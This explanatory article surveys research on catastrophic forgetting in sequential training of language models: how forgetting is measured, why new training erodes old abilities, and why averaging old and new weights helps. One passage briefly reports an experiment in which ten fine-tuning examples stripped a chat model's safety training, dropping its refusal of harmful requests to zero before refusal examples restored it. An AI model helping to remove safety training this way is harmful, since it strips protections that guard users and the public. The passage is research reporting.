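# Catastrophic forgetting in sequential training, and how weight averaging reduces it

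## What is catastrophic forgetting, and how is it measured?

Catastrophic forgetting is a marked loss of a neural network's earlier abilities, caused by training on something new. Psychologists first described it around 1990, in very small networks. It matters again because developers now build language models by sequential training, which means training one model on several datasets or objectives in turn, starting each stage from the weights the last one produced. One remedy that takes little compute is weight averaging, which replaces each weight with a weighted mean of its values before and after the new training. Judging any remedy requires measuring how much a model has forgotten, which is harder than it sounds.

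### How a language model is trained

A neural network turns an input into an output by means of a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. A large language model has billions of them. Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the network's output is far from the wanted one. For a language model reading ordinary text, the loss is high wherever the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. In each gradient step, the training program works out how a small change in every weight would affect the loss on a handful of examples, and then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it:

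θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Fine-tuning means further training a checkpoint that already works, usually on a much smaller and more specialised dataset.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge, but users often need a carefully built prompt to get at it. Some developers extend this stage with a large body of text from one field, such as programming or mathematics.

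Next comes instruction tuning, in which developers fine-tune the base model on requests paired with good responses so that it answers simple questions directly. This is the main use of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training on examples of the desired output.

Preference training uses human judgements of which answers are better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and developers train the model towards answers that the second network scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the compared pairs, without a second network. Many recent models are also trained to reason, either on written-out solutions or by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

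### The networks that forgot their sums

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen (1989) trained a small network on the 17 single-digit additions that contain a one until it got all of them right, then trained it on the 17 that contain a two. In his review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, French (1999) reports that the network's score on the ones problems fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the twos problems. After five more trials it was 1%, and by 15 trials the network got none of the ones problems right.

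People forget too, but more slowly. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a similar task, its memory of the first pairs again collapsed. In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) found that networks that studied items one after another also quickly forgot well-learned items. More learning did not steadily improve his networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones, and sometimes made it worse.

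French treats catastrophic forgetting as an extreme case of the tension between stability and plasticity, which any memory faces. A system has to take in new information without destroying the old. This is hard for a network that stores everything in one shared set of weights, although the same sharing lets it generalise to inputs it has never seen.

Early researchers disagreed about what should count as forgotten. McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff used a strict test that counted an item as forgotten if any output unit was more than 0.5 from its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured "savings", the time a network needs to relearn the old material. They found that a network that failed the strict test completely could often recover its old answers after very little retraining. Later work found networks that could not recover this quickly. French describes a similar result in rats,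 which learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. The return to 40 took them as long as the switch to 8 had. It is still an open question whether forgetting in language models destroys an ability or only makes it inaccessible.

For large language models, the term has broadened. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) uses it for a loss of general knowledge and reasoning after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), deep networks "almost completely lack this ability to learn continually", though people do so easily.

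### Counting answers instead of averaging them

A simple measure of forgetting is the drop in average accuracy on an old task between a test before the new training and a test after it. This measure can miss forgetting because gains and losses cancel, so a model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others shows no change. If G questions go from wrong to right and L go from right to wrong on a test of N questions, accuracy changes by 100(G − L)/N percentage points (*Self-Preservation in Language Models*, 2026).

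For a skill such as recognising cats, this may not matter much, since one cat picture is about as good as another. For knowledge it does. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore compare the two test runs question by question:

F = (questions right before and wrong after) / N

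BT = (questions wrong before and right after) / N

F is forgetting. BT is backward transfer, the effect of new training on old questions when that effect is good.

Most knowledge tests are multiple-choice, which brings in luck. Someone guessing among k options gets one right for every k − 1 wrong. So if a model's accuracy is a, written as a fraction, its wrong answers imply that a further (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions were lucky hits. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many right-to-wrong changes come from luck alone, and subtract them:

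F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

F_true = F − F_chance, or zero if that is negative

The correction for backward transfer works out to the same number.

If a model's score on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, with ten answers in every hundred lost and none gained, raw forgetting is 10%. The model got 20% of the questions wrong before training, which implies that it guessed another 20/3, or about 6.7%, correctly. Multiplying that by the 30% it got wrong afterwards gives an F_chance of 2%, which leaves 8 points of forgetting. (The paper's text gives about 6 for this case, but its formula gives 8.) The model could have forgotten at most what it knew rather than guessed at the start, which is 80 − 6.7 = 73.3%. Harmon and colleagues report this ceiling beside each result, because a model that knew little cannot forget much. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* instead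 divides by the initially correct answers, which makes the same loss 10 out of 80, or 12.5%.

The correction is somewhat too small. Suppose the 80% model is tested twice with no training in between. It answers 73.3% of the questions reliably and guesses the rest, getting another 6.7% right by luck. Three quarters of those lucky answers should be wrong the second time, so 5% of all answers go from right to wrong although nothing has been forgotten. The formula removes only 6.7% × 20%, about 1.3%, because it treats guessed answers as no more likely than others to go wrong later. Real models do not guess evenly, and a model that favours the same option each time will produce fewer accidental changes. Harmon and colleagues also ran a stricter count, keeping only questions on which two runs with different random seeds agreed, and the results closely tracked the corrected figures. Still, one or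 two percentage points of measured forgetting may be noise.

### Forgetting in released models

Harmon and colleagues applied the method to almost 30 pairs of models, each consisting of a released model and the checkpoint it started from. The tests covered close to 100 sub-benchmarks, sorted into categories such as logic, mathematics and liberal arts. They call forgetting low below 10%, moderate between 10% and 20%, and high above 20%. The table gives selected totals from the preprint, which Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) published under the same title. All figures are percentages of questions after the correction for guessing, and B stands for billions of weights.

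| Training stage | Resulting model | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pretraining on one field | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| | Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct 3B | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| | Qwen2.5 Instruct 14B | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| | Qwen2.5 Instruct 32B | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning training from a base model | QwQ 32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
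| | R1 Distill Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| | Qwen2.5 Math Instruct 7B | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| | s1.1 32B | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| The same, much data | INTELLECT-2 32B | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| | OpenThinker2 32B | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Most of the losses are low to moderate, and in many rows the gains are larger. This forgetting is much milder than that of a network that can no longer add one and one. Counting question by question still reveals losses that average accuracy hides. Instruction tuning slightly improved the 14B Qwen model's average accuracy, but the model lost 8% of the answers. Harmon and colleagues suspect that training hardly changed INTELLECT-2, so its 1.3% figure gives a rough idea of the noise.

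The models that did badly in the table, OpenMath2 and the Nemotron models, were trained on mathematics or code alone, while the OpenThinker models had a broader mixture. Across the reasoning models, Harmon and colleagues found less forgetting with mixed data, and little forgetting of any kind when the dataset was small. They saw no visible difference between supervised training and reinforcement learning. Because they compared models built by other people, which differ in many ways at once, these results suggest a cause but don't isolate it. They also tried averaging checkpoints, but did not find it a reliable remedy.

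Larger models tend to forget less on average, but in some categories they forget more. In instruction tuning of the Qwen2.5 family, forgetting in logic falls from 10.9% at 3B to 4.6% at 32B, while forgetting in culture rises from 11.7% to 15.2%. In general knowledge it rises from 6.8% to 15.3%, with a peak of 23.4% at 14B. Forgetting is also high in these two categories in other models. Llama 3.1, for example, lost 25.3% in culture and 20.6% in knowledge, compared with 5.9% in science and technology. But the culture category consists of only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films, and the knowledge category includes a test of counting objects, so these results are weak evidence that instruction tuning removes a model's cultural knowledge.

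Some of what looks like forgetting is a failure to answer in the expected format. For example, a model specialised in code may "forget" who was president of the United States only because it answers and then goes on to write a program, so the scoring software misses the answer and marks it wrong. Harmon and colleagues found that the code and mathematics models seemed to forget a lot when tested with a bare chat prompt, but most of this disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples to show the format. They also used a second language model to find answers that the software had missed. This reduced the outliers, especially Qwen2.5 Math Instruct, but did not change the general pattern.

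*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a project that taught models to reason in Greek, goes further and concludes that its fine-tuned models still had almost everything they seemed to have forgotten. An apparent loss of common sense came from answer formatting. General ability held steady in two model families, and the third still showed a drop of 3.2 points in Greek after the researchers fixed its answer format. The only loss the project counts as genuine was the habit of answering in the required format. Users may reasonably mind that too, but it is probably easier to fix than lost knowledge.

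### Why other studies find large losses

Harmon and colleagues rated seven of ten earlier papers on forgetting in language models as reporting high levels. In one, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 7B parameters and saw a drop of around 10% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, with worse forgetting in larger models. Much of the disagreement with the map comes from who trained the models. Continual learning researchers often train a model on separate tasks in sequence, which makes forgetting more likely. Harmon and colleagues tested finished products, whose developers had good reason to choose a data mixture that kept the model generally useful and, presumably, to discard the runs that went badly.

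Very small models can suffer severe losses. *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026) used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights lost up to 16.0 points on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, after training on general conversation, and up to 21.9 points after training on code. Small size cannot fully explain these losses, because a Falcon model with only 0.5 billion weights gained up to 10.9 points on the same test after the same conversational training.

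Repeated updates can also cause large losses. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a model that was taught twenty new facts in twenty successive updates, using varied examples of each fact. Its mean score on an unrelated set of 100 questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Training on repeated statements of each fact instead caused a different problem. Among the facts on which the model then failed every question, 68.8% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact written later. The model seems to have retrieved the wrong fact, and the paper suggests that it may have lost access to the original facts without losing the facts themselves.

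Reasoning training can also harm skills not covered by the text-only tests in Harmon and colleagues' map. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues found that open reasoning models, including ones that handle images, had become worse at basic skills such as perception. They warn that this can happen when reinforcement learning runs for a long time with nothing to keep the model near its starting point.

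Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) challenge the reassuring picture most directly in *CapTrack*, because their models are recent and not tiny. They further trained seven instruction-tuned models, from 4B to 80B parameters, on mixtures of general data with legal or medical data. In a controlled comparison, supervised fine-tuning lowered the capabilities they tracked by an average of 12.66%, while DPO lowered them by less than 3%. Applying DPO after supervised fine-tuning recovered part of the loss. Larger models did not consistently forget less. *CapTrack* is also better evidence on preference training than Harmon and colleagues' map, which has no separate entry for that stage.

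Thede and colleagues report change relative to the original model, so a fall in accuracy from 50% to 45% counts as −10%, even though the model answers only five fewer questions in a hundred correctly. Their averages also cover behaviour as well as knowledge, and some of the largest changes are in behaviour. After supervised fine-tuning on legal data, Gemma models wrote much shorter answers (−39.3% on verbosity) and were far less willing to attempt underspecified requests (−54.9%). Thede and colleagues call any change below −20% "catastrophic", but they accept that some of these changes are trade-offs, and a lawyer might welcome the shorter answers.

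Other losses are harder to excuse. Llama models dropped by up to 29.4% on tests in other languages. An 80B Qwen model's multilingual score fell by 16.4% after legal training, but the usual checks showed no forgetting, because the model improved by 0.4% on a demanding version of MMLU and by 0.7% at following instructions.

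## Why does new training damage old abilities?

A network uses the same weights for everything it can do, but the loss that guides each gradient step depends only on the new data. If a step lowers that loss and spoils an old ability along the way, training simply carries on, because the new data contain nothing that would show the damage. For a small step, the effect on the old task is roughly

change in L_old ≈ −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new

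When the two slopes point in broadly the same direction, the dot product is positive and the old task improves along with the new one. When they point in opposing directions, the old task gets worse. After thorough training on the old task, ∇L_old is close to zero, so this estimate is not very informative. The harm then depends on how steeply the old loss rises along the path the weights take, and it rises much more steeply in some directions than in others.

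### Forgetting in linear regression

Linear regression is simple enough to work all this out exactly. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, studied a model that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. The model has so many weights that infinitely many settings fit any one task perfectly. Gradient descent, if it runs until the error is zero, stops at the perfect setting nearest to where it started. Each new task therefore projects the weights onto its own set of solutions:

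θ_t = θ_{t−1} + X_t⁺(y_t − X_t θ_{t−1})

Here X_t contains the inputs of task t, and y_t contains the right answers. The term in brackets is the error of the old weights on the new task, and the pseudoinverse X_t⁺ turns that error into the smallest weight change that removes it.

A simple example is a model with two weights, both starting at 0. Task A requires the first weight to be 1, and task B requires the two weights to add up to 2. Training on A gives (1, 0). Training on B then moves the weights to the nearest point where they sum to 2, which is (1.5, 0.5). The model now gets B right, but its answer on A is 1.5 instead of 1. The weights are still closer than before to (1, 1), which solves both tasks. Their distance from that point was 1.41 at the start, 1 after training on A, and 0.71 after training on B. Another round of A and B leads to (1.25, 0.75), which halves the error on A, and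 every further round halves it again.

As long as some setting of the weights solves all the tasks, a projection never moves the weights further from that setting. How much the model forgets along the way depends on the angle between the tasks' inputs. The model would have forgotten nothing if B had been a copy of A, or if B had involved only the second weight, which would have put the inputs at right angles. In a single pass, the model forgets most between these two extremes, and in this two-weight model the worst angle is 45 degrees, the angle in the example. If training repeats the tasks many times, nearly parallel tasks become the worst, because each projection makes so little progress.

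In real networks, too, forgetting can be worst for tasks of intermediate similarity. *Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026) cites an experiment by Ramasesh and colleagues in which this happened, but also cites theoretical work in which forgetting keeps growing as tasks become more alike.

### When forgetting fades

Evron and colleagues measure forgetting after k rounds of training as the average squared error on all the tasks seen so far. They call it catastrophic if, in the worst case, it does not shrink towards zero as k grows. This can happen when the tasks and their order are unrestricted, but not when a fixed collection of T tasks repeats in a cycle. Ignoring constants and the scale of the data, forgetting in a cycle is at most T²/√k, and for some collections it is as bad as T²/k. If the task for each round is chosen at random, the expected forgetting is at most d/k, where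 d is the number of weights.

That last bound is useless for a model with billions of weights unless k is also in the billions. In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) proved that forgetting under random ordering is at most about 1/k^(1/4), however many weights the model has. They also proved a bound of 1/T^(1/4) for a random sequence in which each task appears only once, so a long enough shuffled sequence prevents catastrophic forgetting even if the model never returns to an earlier task. These bounds shrink slowly, though, since halving them takes sixteen times as many tasks. In the worst known case for random orders, forgetting shrinks like 1/k, so the true rate may be much faster.

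These guarantees do not carry over easily to language models, because developers don't shuffle their training stages. The proofs also assume that one setting of the weights solves every task, which is false when a new task contradicts an old one. In that case, some forgetting is desirable.

### Erased or out of reach

In the linear model, a wrong answer on an old task means that the weights no longer fit that task. A language model can also fail on an old task that it still has the ability to do. *Understanding catastrophic forgetting in language models via implicit inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) argues that fine-tuning skews the model's inference about which task a prompt calls for, and that a well-chosen prompt can bring the old ability back.

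*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on invented people, so the researchers knew exactly which facts the model had seen. They trained a model on facts about 100,000 people, such as their birthdays and employers, and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 steps.

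Zheng and colleagues then briefly retrained the damaged model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining never showed the answers to the other half, so it would not have helped with them if the model had lost the facts. Accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100% for models taken from the first 150 steps of training on the new people, and to 96% for the model taken at the end. Without the retraining, the final model scored only about 20%. So nearly all of the apparent loss was a loss of access to the facts, and only a few points came from losing the facts themselves. The first 150 steps also changed the weights in much the same directions as the earlier question-answering training had. They conclude that those steps mostly undid that training and left the facts intact.

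They also reproduced a result about safety training. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples designed to make it completely obedient cut its score on a test of refusing harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten examples of refusals then brought the score back to about 99%. This recovery is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because ten refusals might be enough to teach a capable model to refuse even if it had never learned to.

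Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a case in which old facts return without any retraining on old material. They too used invented people, but they split the possible answers into two halves. For example, people in group A had hometowns from the first half of a list of cities, and those in group B had hometowns from the second half. After the model had learned both groups, they trained it on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Its recall of A collapsed almost at once, partly recovered as this training continued, and then slowly and permanently declined.

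The explanation starts from the fact that questions about different people look much alike. If c is the share of their internal representation that they have in common, then training on new facts moves the representation of every old fact at a speed of about

−c × (average error signal on the new facts)

Early in training on B, the new facts all push the model towards B's half of the answers. This shifts A's facts too, so the model answers questions about them from B's half. But A's facts keep their positions relative to one another, so the information that distinguishes them survives.

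The recovery depends on normalisation, a step inside the network that rescales each internal signal to a fixed size. Because the total size is fixed, a large common shift shrinks the part of the signal that is specific to each person. Once the network begins to learn the new people individually, this shrinking makes it less accurate on them, so training reverses the shift. The later decline has a different cause. Learning each new fact also slightly changes the old ones, and these changes add up instead of cancelling out.

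Palit and colleagues checked this by subtracting the common shift from the model's outputs. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They then ran a similar test on a real language model, OLMo 2 1B, using facts it could already recall. When the new facts were random details about invented people, accuracy on the old facts fell and then recovered, as before. When the new facts were the makers of real products, accuracy on the old facts did not recover. The kind of product hints at the kind of maker, so the shared shift stayed useful and training never reversed it. In both cases, removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Removing the single direction also erased some of the new facts, but for a given accuracy on new facts, the edited model recalled more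 old ones.

This evidence comes from one small model and one kind of knowledge, and Palit and colleagues expect the natural recovery to be weaker on real data. Still, both groups of experiments indicate that a sudden collapse early in training is mostly loss of access and that true erasure is slower, although a user can't get the answer in either case.

### How far the weights move

A dispute over evolution strategies suggests that how far training moves a model's weights is only loosely related to how much the model forgets. These methods tune a model without computing gradients. They try many random changes to the weights, score each altered model, and move the weights towards the changes that scored well. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compared them with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question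 and rewards the better ones. Evolution strategies moved the weights about 1,000 times as far in the same number of steps, and the model's score on an old task steadily fell.

Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, dispute that "forgetting" is the right word. They found that scores on old tasks drift and often recover during the same training run, and that reinforcement learning can cause such drift too. They attribute the drift to the weights moving at random along the many directions that hardly affect the new task. A penalty that pulls the weights back towards their starting values steadied the old scores without hurting performance on the new task. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that performance on other tasks generally held up, although the weights moved far. In its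 harder setting, average scores on non-mathematical tests rose. It points out that the evidence for catastrophic forgetting came from a small training set, one model and a single old test, so broad forgetting is hard to tell apart from overfitting.

Forgetting may depend more on the direction of a weight update than on its size. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry Conflict*, trained Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B on sequences of tasks and looked for measures that correlate with forgetting. The size of an update had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the loss on old tasks (1 would be a perfect match in ordering). Their own measure uses ΔᵀΔ, where Δ is the change in a weight matrix. This product records which input directions the change acts on and how strongly. They compare it with the same quantity for the changes the model has already accumulated. The mismatch between the two had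 a correlation of 0.59 with forgetting overall, rising from 0.16 in the smallest model to 0.86 in the largest. Comparing the updates for separate tasks with one another gave a correlation of only 0.30.

The 14B figure is striking, but it is a correlation, and it doesn't show that the mismatch causes the forgetting, since both tend to grow as a sequence goes on. The measure is also highest when two updates act on entirely separate input directions, where linear regression predicts no interference. Until someone explains this conflict, the measure is more useful as a warning sign than as an explanation of forgetting.

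### How far the answers move

Instead of comparing weights, one can compare what the model says before and after training. KL divergence does this. For a given prompt, with π₀(y) the probability that the starting model gives to answer y, and π(y) the probability after training,

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ_y π₀(y) log(π₀(y)/π(y))

The KL divergence between the starting model and the trained model is zero if their output probabilities are the same, and large if the trained model gives almost no probability to answers that were likely under the starting model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) claims that this divergence predicts forgetting even when it is measured only on prompts from the new task. That would be very useful, because nobody can test a language model on everything it could do before the new training.

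In one study, researchers trained a 3B Qwen model separately on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They ran supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with dozens of different settings, then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and unrelated old ones. As the new skill improved, old abilities stayed nearly unchanged with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. Larger models of 7B and 14B showed the same trade-off under supervised fine-tuning.

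To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues switched to a network small enough to train hundreds of times. It first learned to recognise items of clothing and to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. It answered the digit question by naming any digit of the right kind, so "0" was a correct response to a picture of a 4. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), whichever training method they used. Measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58%, and changes in the network's internal activity explained 52% to 55%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

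The digit task also shows why reinforcement learning might stay close to the starting model. Suppose that, for a picture of an even digit, the network gives 40% to "0", 40% to the other even digits and 20% to odd ones. Reinforcement learning samples from these answers and rewards the correct ones, so in the ideal case it removes the odd digits and scales up the rest, which gives 50% and 50%. In one of the supervised versions the label for every even digit was "0", which pushes that answer to 100%. Both networks are now perfectly accurate, but the KL divergence of the new answers from the old is 0.22 in the first case and 0.92 in the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the correct solution closest to the start. (The theorem, like these two figures, uses KL in the opposite direction, with the trained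 model first. In the tiny network that version predicts forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93.)

If closeness to the original network is what matters, supervised training towards a close solution should cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the digit task, where they could calculate the correct labels that would change the network least. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because it changes the distance while keeping the method the same. Shenfeld and colleagues say they still cannot explain how a shift on the new task damages the old ones.

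### Learning from the model's own answers

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains on-policy, meaning on answers the current model has just produced, and pushes the model away from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately on the science questions and found that the on-policy data accounted for the reduced forgetting. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers forgot as little as GRPO. A method that trained on both correct and wrong answers from other sources forgot about as much as ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

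Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) independently reached the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8B parameters, each on one of three tasks: IFEval (following precise instructions), MMLU, or Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target). The supervised models learned from correct answers written by a 70B Llama model. In the table, a gain is the percentage-point rise in accuracy on the trained task, and a drop is the average percentage-point fall on the other tasks, including tests of mathematics and safety. A negative drop is an improvement.

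| Model | Training | IFEval: gain / drop | MMLU: gain / drop | Countdown: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| | GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Supervised | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| | GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

This is surprising because, in theory, one would expect reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to cause more forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(π*‖π), where π* is the ideal model, and this heavily penalises a model for leaving out anything that π* does. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse, KL(π‖π*), which lets a model settle on one part of π* and ignore the rest.

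Chen and colleagues use bell curves to resolve the puzzle. The ideal model has two humps: a large one at −3, which represents old knowledge and holds 75% of the probability, and a smaller one at 3.5 for the new task. Suppose first that the model in training has a single hump, which starts near the old one. To learn the new task, it has to move or stretch that hump, and it forgets badly under both supervised and reinforcement training. By the time its overlap with the new hump has risen by 0.9 (complete overlap is 1), the supervised version has lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old hump and the reinforcement version has lost 0.70, which matches the textbook expectation.

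In the two-hump case, the model starts with a large hump of probability near the old knowledge and a smaller one at 0.5, part of the way to the new task. Reinforcement learning draws samples from the model itself, and those near the small hump move it to 3.5 while the large one stays largely intact. Supervised training draws all its samples from the new task. To cover them, it stretches the small hump and takes probability from the large one, which reduces overlap with the old knowledge by 0.12. A lower learning rate avoids this loss, but the model then fails to learn the new task. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model resembles the two-hump case because it can already do many things. However, when they placed the new task further from the small hump, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting.

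Further experiments on the language models tested other possible explanations. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for Llama models on IFEval. REINFORCE, an older and simpler reinforcement learning method, learned less than GRPO but forgot similarly little in most cases. But the data have to be reasonably fresh. Supervised training on correct answers the model had produced before training began still caused severe forgetting, while generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most or all of it.

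Their results give less support to KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting, with a correlation of only 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. A 1B Llama model trained on Countdown with GRPO had a KL of 70.6 and forgot nothing, while the same model trained on MMLU with its own initial answers had a KL of 39.3 and lost 34.6 points on the other tasks. Pooling such different tasks may explain part of the weak correlation, but a higher KL doesn't always mean more forgetting within a single task either. On MMLU, a 1.5B Qwen model lost 14.0 points at a KL of 3.0 with one kind of supervised data, and 11.9 points at a KL of 9.2 with another. KL distinguishes reinforcement learning from supervised training well, but it is much less reliable for ranking supervised runs by how much they forget.

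In released reasoning models, by contrast, Harmon and colleagues saw no visible difference between supervised and reinforcement training. This suggests that a developer with a broad mixture of data can avoid most of the harm that supervised training does in controlled experiments. It does not refute those experiments, which compare methods on the same narrow task. Low forgetting is also possible without on-policy data. DPO can learn from stored answers, and in *CapTrack* it did far less damage than supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because its loss compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting point.

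## Why can an average of old and new weights keep both abilities?

As a formula, the average of an old and a new checkpoint is

θ_avg = (1 − α)θ_old + αθ_new

The mixing share α is the share of the newer weights in the average, so α = 0 gives the old model and α = 1 gives the new one. It is not obvious why values in between should work, because weights act in combination, and averaging two working networks weight by weight could easily produce a network that does neither job.

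### How averaging can go wrong

Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by its own weight and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network adds their outputs. With weights 1 and −1, it computes the absolute value of x, since one unit handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. With weights −1 and 1, it computes the same function. Averaging the two sets of weights gives 0 and 0, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

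Larger networks have the same problem on a huge scale. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that the units in a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, so a network with L hidden layers of n units each has (n!)^L equivalent versions. A single hidden layer of ten units has about 3.6 million. Two networks that start from different random weights end up with unrelated orderings, so averaging their weights mixes units that don't correspond.

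According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), loss commonly stays low along the straight line between two networks' weights when the units of one network have been reordered to match the other's, or when the networks share an early part of their training.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measured how much training the networks have to share. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy on the same data in a different random order. They then tested 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the copies. The error barrier is the highest error on the line minus the mean error of the two copies, and they treated anything under 2% as no barrier. A line without a barrier is a low-loss path, and this property is called linear mode connectivity.

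When the copies split at the very beginning, they had identical random weights, yet in all but the smallest network the error for weights between their trained weights rose to the level of random guessing. Splitting the copies later removed this rise in error. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the copies had to share the first 3% of training for one network and 1.5% for another. On the much larger ImageNet collection, they had to share the first 20% and 16%. The shorter training time left after a later split does not explain the improvement, because the results were the same when Frankle and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 copies a full-length training run after the split.

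Starting both copies from the same partly trained network is therefore enough, though starting them from the same random weights is not. Sequential training easily meets this condition, because the new checkpoint starts from the finished old one. Each unit already has a function when the new training begins, and usually keeps a similar one. But Frankle and colleagues trained both copies on the same task, so their result does not show what happens when the second stage uses a different task.

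### Halfway back costs a quarter

The main argument for averaging comes from the shape of the loss near its minimum. Suppose the old training has reached a minimum of the old loss. The slope there is zero, so what matters is the curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. If Δ = θ_new − θ_old is the change made by the new training, then the new weights' loss on the old task is roughly

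L_old(θ_new) ≈ L_old(θ_old) + ½ΔᵀHΔ

where H, the Hessian, is a matrix that records the curvature in every direction. The last term is the forgetting, measured as a rise in loss. Call it F. The average lies only αΔ away from the old weights, and Δ appears twice in the formula, so the average's forgetting is α²F.

The same reasoning applies to the new task. Let G be the old weights' excess loss on that task. The average is (1 − α)Δ short of the new weights, so if the new weights are at a minimum of the new task's loss, the average has an excess loss of (1 − α)²G.

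| Mixing share α | Forgetting that remains | Gain on the new task that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 94% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 99% |

An equal average of the old and new weights keeps more than half of the gain on the new task with less than half of the forgetting. This is because the old task's loss rises very little when the weights first move away from the old minimum, and the new task's loss falls very little as they get close to the new one. If both losses changed in proportion to the distance travelled, the average would keep half of the gain and half of the forgetting, and averaging would have little benefit.

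If both tasks matter equally, the total excess loss is α²F + (1 − α)²G, which is smallest at

α* = G/(F + G)

For example, α is 0.25 when an update adds three times as much loss on the old task as it removes on the new one. *BECAME* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula from Bayes' rule, using the old weights and their curvature as the prior for the new task. The old task then acts as a quadratic penalty on moving away from the old weights.

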